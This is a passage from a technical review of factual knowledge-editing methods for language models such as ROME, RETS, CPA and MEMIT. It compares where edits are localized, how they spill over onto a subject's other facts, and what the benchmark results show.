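| Prompt | Layer with the strongest trace |
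|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The traced location of the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle shifted between layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs closer study. Still, the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model, so they are stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a single layer than against using it as a rough guide.

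In the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" ranked among the top ten tokens as early as layer 2 or 3 when "downtown" appeared shortly before the answer. It did not rank that high so early when "downtown" came at the start of the sentence. A token's high rank in a decoded intermediate vector may therefore reflect an association between nearby words rather than recall of a fact about the subject.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, studied the effect of wording on a larger scale. They looked for "knowledge neurons", the individual MLP neurons that seem responsible for a fact, and checked whether different phrasings of the fact led to the same ones. They classed a fact as inconsistent if too few of its neurons appeared for more than one phrasing. In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods of finding the neurons. That share depends on the cutoff,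 but even for the consistent facts, less than a fifth of the neurons overlapped on average.

When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons they had found for one phrasing, the generalization score for other phrasings was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. They propose that neurons correspond to particular queries more than to facts, and that attention selects the neurons a query needs.

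This is a stronger objection to editing individual neurons than to ROME, which changes a whole matrix and relies on a key that varies little with the phrasing.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Liu and colleagues do this when they present their editor's performance as support for their account of how models recall facts.

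Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a counterexample involving truthfulness. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. These 16 worked much better than random sets when the heads' outputs were adjusted with a simple method. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best adjustment for each set, random heads often did just as well. They then adjusted 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these, each adjusted alone, worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

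The experiment concerns a general tendency rather than individual facts, and it changes attention heads rather than MLPs. Still, it shows that a powerful enough optimizer can produce the desired behavior by editing places with no special connection to it. ROME also optimizes the vector it inserts, so installing a new object at a site is weak evidence that the old one was stored there. Side effects may be more informative, since edits at two sites could install a fact equally well but differ in what else they change.

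Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the best defense of localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, though they accept much of this criticism. They distinguish methods that measure only a component's effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that identify the component's role in recall. They tested both kinds of method on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the selected components. Choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

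Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that look up facts about the subject. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the layers where accuracy rose most sharply. For CounterFact, they looked for MLPs that affect the answer through the components that later extract it. Edits to these MLPs held up better when the questions were multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned.

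So the right kind of localization can improve an edit, at least by these measures. But Guo and colleagues recommend editing the MLPs that add facts to the subject's representation, which favors the subject side of recall over the relation side. They argue that changing only the later extraction stage leaves the old fact inside the model, where a different prompt may still retrieve it. If the last relation token belongs to that later stage, an edit there could leave Messi's club unchanged but still fail when someone asks about his native language in different words.

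## Editing at the relation words, and repairs that stay at the subject

If ROME causes spillover because it edits before the model has processed the relation, an edit made after the relation should cause less. Liu and colleagues built an editor, RETS, on this idea. Other researchers have kept the edit at the subject's name and changed how ROME computes the new value. These repairs also test the cause of the spillover, because they change different steps of the same procedure.

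### How RETS works

RETS takes its key at the last relation token. It edits layer 36 of 48 in GPT2-XL, 18 of 28 in GPT-J and 23 of 32 in Llama-2, which are all later than the layers ROME edits. Attention can bring information about the subject to that token, so the key can reflect both the subject and the relation. RETS finds the new value with ROME's optimization, including the penalty based on "[subject] is a".

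Prompts with the same relation have similar keys at this token, so an edit to Messi's native language might also change other people's. To limit this, Liu and colleagues ran the original model on prompts about many subjects and recorded the keys, K_r, and values, V_r, at the last relation token. RETS then solves:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_r - V_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

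The second term, which they call the subject constraint, penalizes changes to the recorded values. The original matrix W already returns V_r for K_r, and ROME assumes that W also fits K to V as well as possible. Setting the derivative to zero therefore gives:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,M = \Lambda\,k^{*T}, \qquad M = C + K_rK_r^T$$

Multiplying by the inverse of M gives the update, and the condition on k* fixes Λ:

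$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(M^{-1}k^*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(M^{-1}k^*)^Tk^*}$$

This is ROME's formula with M in place of C. The inverse of M shrinks directions that many of the recorded keys share, so the edit relies more on what distinguishes k* from those keys, such as traces of Messi's name.

For example, suppose a key has two components, the first for the relation and the second for the subject, the edited key is (1, 1), and C is the identity matrix. Suppose also that the recorded keys all point along the relation direction, and that K_rK_rᵀ has 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The table shows how much of the edit reaches each prompt.

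| Prompt | Key | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, edited relation | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Another subject, same relation | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Edited subject, another relation | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The constraint protects other subjects, but it lets more of the edit reach the edited subject's other relations. Real keys have thousands of components, so they should be easier to separate, but the measured scores move in the same directions.

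### What RETS gains and loses

| Model and editor | Relation specificity | Subject specificity | Generalization | Fluency | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 41.1 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 622.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT2-XL, RETS | 78.5 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 577.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT2-XL, RETS without constraint | 86.9 | 35.1 | 67.2 | 626.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 620.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 542.4 | 80.7 |
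| GPT-J, RETS without constraint | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 | 618.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 53.6 | 77.4 | 93.4 | not tested | 81.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, RETS | 83.1 | 72.3 | 74.6 | not tested | 82.1 |

RETS raised relation specificity by 30 to 37 points. After the edit to Messi's language, GPT2-XL still gave FC Barcelona as his club. But RETS carried the new fact over to far fewer paraphrases than ROME did, and it affected other subjects more. On the average score, which combines efficacy, generalization and the two kinds of specificity, RETS scored slightly higher than ROME and PMET (79.3) on GPT2-XL, but lower than both on GPT-J, where PMET scored 83.5.

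The rows without the constraint are the best evidence that position matters. ROME mostly damages other facts about the same subject, while the unconstrained edit at the relation mostly damages the same fact about other subjects. RETS also edits a later layer than ROME, which could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues tested this by running both editors across many layers on 50 prompts, and RETS in the middle-to-late layers gave more balanced results than ROME at any layer.

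They explain the losses by comparing keys. At the last relation token, the average cosine similarity was 0.54 between prompts about different subjects and 0.39 between paraphrases of the same fact. So a plain edit there tends to affect other subjects more than it affects rewordings of the edited fact. At the subject's name, keys hardly differ between rewordings and are almost perpendicular between subjects.

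*ALOE*, which separates the write problem from the address problem, has a similar weakness. It learns when to activate an edit from the whole request, using prompts about the same subject's other relations as negative examples. In tests on three models, it installed at least 95.5% of the new facts and left at least 98.1% of its out-of-scope answers unchanged, but it produced the new fact for only 22% to 47% of paraphrases. Most rewordings never activated the edit. An address that depends on the relation can therefore depend too much on the prompt's wording.

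The constraint in RETS uses 20,000 prompts from CounterFact, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues score subject specificity, and they don't mention excluding test prompts from those 20,000. The constraint may therefore work less well on other data. It also seems to cause the drop in fluency, since fluency recovered without it. Fluency here measures how varied the word pairs and triples in generated text are. Liu and colleagues designed and tested RETS only for single edits.

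### Changing the value but keeping the key

Liu and colleagues give a different explanation in their follow-up, *Causal Path Alignment* (CPA), first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They now attribute the problem to the search for the new value, which can produce a vector that promotes the new object whenever the subject appears. They call this the subject-dominant shortcut.

To look for it, they computed gradients of the loss during 100 edits on GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5 7B. The gradients were large at both the last subject token and the last relation token, so the search could have used either. When they then traced the edited models, the effect of the MLPs on the answer had grown sharply at the last subject token and much less at the last relation token. In one example, about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the strongest effect at the subject rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

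The tracing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME inserts the new fact at the last subject token. Restoring the activation there should bring the new object back whether or not the edit spills over. The definition of the shortcut also overstates the problem. Under that definition, the new object's probability hardly depends on the relation, yet the same edited models still preferred the original answer on 46% to 71% of prompts about other relations.

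The repair is a better test of the diagnosis. CPA finds the new value in two phases:

1. It picks a later layer and adjusts the vector at the last relation token until the model predicts the new object. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.
2. It holds this target vector fixed and returns to the subject's name in the earlier layer. There it searches for a value that makes the model reproduce the target vector at the last relation token:

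$$\mathcal{L}_2(v_s) = \|F(v_s, p) - h_r^*\|$$

Here h_r* is the target from the first phase, and F gives the vector that the model computes at that position when v_s replaces the MLP's output at the subject. The new object doesn't appear in this loss, so promoting it directly doesn't lower the loss. But v_s can still promote it directly, because later layers can attend to the subject's name. CPA then writes v_s into the matrix with ROME's usual formula. In GPT-J, CPA edits layer 6 and takes its target from layer 11.

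Zhang and colleagues proposed another way to improve the value, called Learn the Inference (LTI), in the paper that introduced EVOKE. They give the unedited model the new fact as a sentence before the question and record how it responds. LTI then searches for a value that makes the edited model's subject vector and predictions resemble those of the prompted model. Without the requirement on predictions, LTI did little better than ROME.

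The follow-up by Liu and colleagues compares all these methods on relation specificity, in percent:

| Model | ROME | ROME with LTI | ROME with CPA | RETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 45.7 | 57.2 | 72.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-J | 52.8 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.9 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 83.2 |

CPA and LTI keep ROME's key, so the edited matrix still returns the same value whether the question is about Messi's language or his club. Relation specificity nevertheless rose by as much as 31 points, so editing before the relation doesn't by itself make spillover inevitable. Later layers can often recover the right club if the new value retains enough information.

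CPA installed at least 96% of the new facts, matched or exceeded ROME's subject specificity, and barely changed fluency. On Qwen2.5 7B, it also raised the relation specificity of two other editors, from 64.7% to 90.6% for MEMIT and from 65.0% to 88.9% for AlphaEdit, although 6% to 8% of the edits then failed.

The main weakness may again be paraphrases, which the CounterFact comparison leaves out. On GPT-J, taking the target from different layers moved relation specificity and generalization in opposite directions. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, CPA scored 71.0% on generalization, compared with 94.2% for ROME, and 87.1% on efficacy, compared with 99.9% for ROME. Liu and colleagues suggest that CPA has trouble finding a stable target vector in questions.

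Zhang and colleagues also developed DiKE, the editor they tested on FINE-KED. They first train a small network to split a subject's vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part that carries other facts. DiKE then edits the related part and adds a term to the weight update to protect the other part. On GPT-J, DiKE kept 71.3% of the subject's other facts, compared with 50.3% for ROME and 87.6% before editing. ROME kept 61.0% when they gave it several of the subject's other facts as constraints for each edit.

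### Why RETS failed on one model

Moving the edit to the relation words doesn't guarantee that a subject's other facts will stay unchanged. On Qwen2.5 7B, RETS scored almost 18 points below ROME on relation specificity, the measure it was meant to improve. Its subject specificity was 42.7%, compared with 82.2% for ROME.

This failure is hard to interpret because the same paper's results on EVOKE show the opposite pattern. RETS raised the share of EVOKE prompts on which Qwen2.5 7B preferred the correct answer over the new object from 42.6% to 70.5%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, where RETS did well on CounterFact, it lowered this share from 45.3% to 29.0%. Liu and colleagues took the settings from the original RETS code, and their first paper had not tested Qwen models. A poor choice of layer or the use of CounterFact prompts in the constraint could explain some of the inconsistency.

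### Attention to the edited subject

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a later part of the model, the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. In GPT-J, edits that changed attention more tended to give the new object a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.62 on prompts about other relations. The correlation was stronger for extra attention to the subject than for changes in attention to other tokens.

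To test whether attention causes the errors, they used two kinds of prompts, some about the subject's other relations and some that state the new fact before asking about another subject. They ran the unedited model on these prompts and stored its attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. They then put these weights into the edited model, ten layers at a time. With the original weights in middle-to-upper layers, the new object's probability fell by 54.0% for one kind of prompt and 89.6% for the other, relative to the edited model. The correct answer became more likely for both.

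ROME changes only an MLP, so the attention shift must come from the new value. Wang and colleagues try to prevent the shift while searching for that value by penalizing heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. Penalizing all heads worked less well.

| Model | ROME | ROME with the penalty | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11.9 | 27.8 | 79.7 |
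| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 47.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 15.1 | 34.9 | 83.8 |

The penalty raised the pass rates on other relations and lowered the rate on paraphrases by about three points, but it recovered less than a third of what ROME had lost on other relations. One reason may be that the penalty uses only prompts about the edited relation. Another may be that attention weights control how much information a head copies from the subject, while the edit also changes the information itself.

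Excess attention may also be part of how edits work. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that masking one shared set of weight positions reversed over 80% of the edits used to find the mask and 70% of edits on unseen facts. It concludes that ROME and MEMIT succeed by hijacking attention and leave the old knowledge in place. If so, a penalty strong enough to remove all the excess attention might also remove the new fact.

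Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found that middle-to-late attention contributes most to the new object under ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and even prompting with the new fact. Successful edits therefore share this reliance on attention, which doesn't in itself indicate spillover. They also built a method that steers activations in these later layers without changing any weights. On Llama-2 7B, its relation specificity on RippleEdits was 33%, compared with 53% for ROME. On GPT2-XL it did slightly better than ROME, with 32% against 27%. The test covered only 120 edits, but it is another case in which intervening later failed to protect the subject's other facts.

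### A test that changes only the learning rate

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) test the value explanation most directly, in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They too note that the data for an edit can't rule out the subject-dominant shortcut, so details of the search decide whether the model follows it.

One such detail is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in the search for the new value. ROME and MEMIT use 0.5, and most later editing methods copied this setting. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces extremely long vectors, which MEMIT then rescales to a length that is still unusual for the model. After MEMIT edited Llama 3.1 8B, the new object was more likely than the correct answer on 72.9% of prompts about other relations, up from 2.2% before editing.

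They then lowered the learning rate to 0.01 and changed nothing else in MEMIT. The new vectors fell within the model's normal range, and this version beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure. The edit was still made at the subject's name, with the same key and aim, so the improvement must come from the value. This is strong evidence that part of the spillover is an avoidable result of how editors search for the value. But the comparison covers only one model and includes neither RETS nor CPA.

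Liu and colleagues used ROME's learning rate of 0.5 for both RETS and CPA. Some of the two methods' advantage over ROME may therefore come from compensating for a poor learning rate that a simpler change would have fixed.

### Whether the explanations exclude one another

The explanations in Liu and colleagues' two papers fit together as parts of one process, though they conflict if each is read as the single root cause. The first paper attributes the problem to the position of the edit, while the second largely removes the problem without moving the edit. In the combined process, the loss can be low even when the value promotes the new object too broadly, and large steps make such a value more likely. The key at the subject's name then brings this value into prompts about every relation, and attention carries too much of it to the end of the prompt.

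This account explains why such different repairs can all help. RETS limits which prompts receive the value, while CPA, LTI, DiKE and a lower learning rate make the value less harmful. Wang and colleagues' penalty also changes the value, but by targeting a later effect.

This account leaves open how much each stage contributes. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies the position of the edit and the learning rate separately, on the same facts and models. If ROME with a low learning rate matched RETS on relation specificity, position would matter much less than Liu and colleagues first proposed. A large remaining gap would be stronger evidence that the shared key contributes to the problem.
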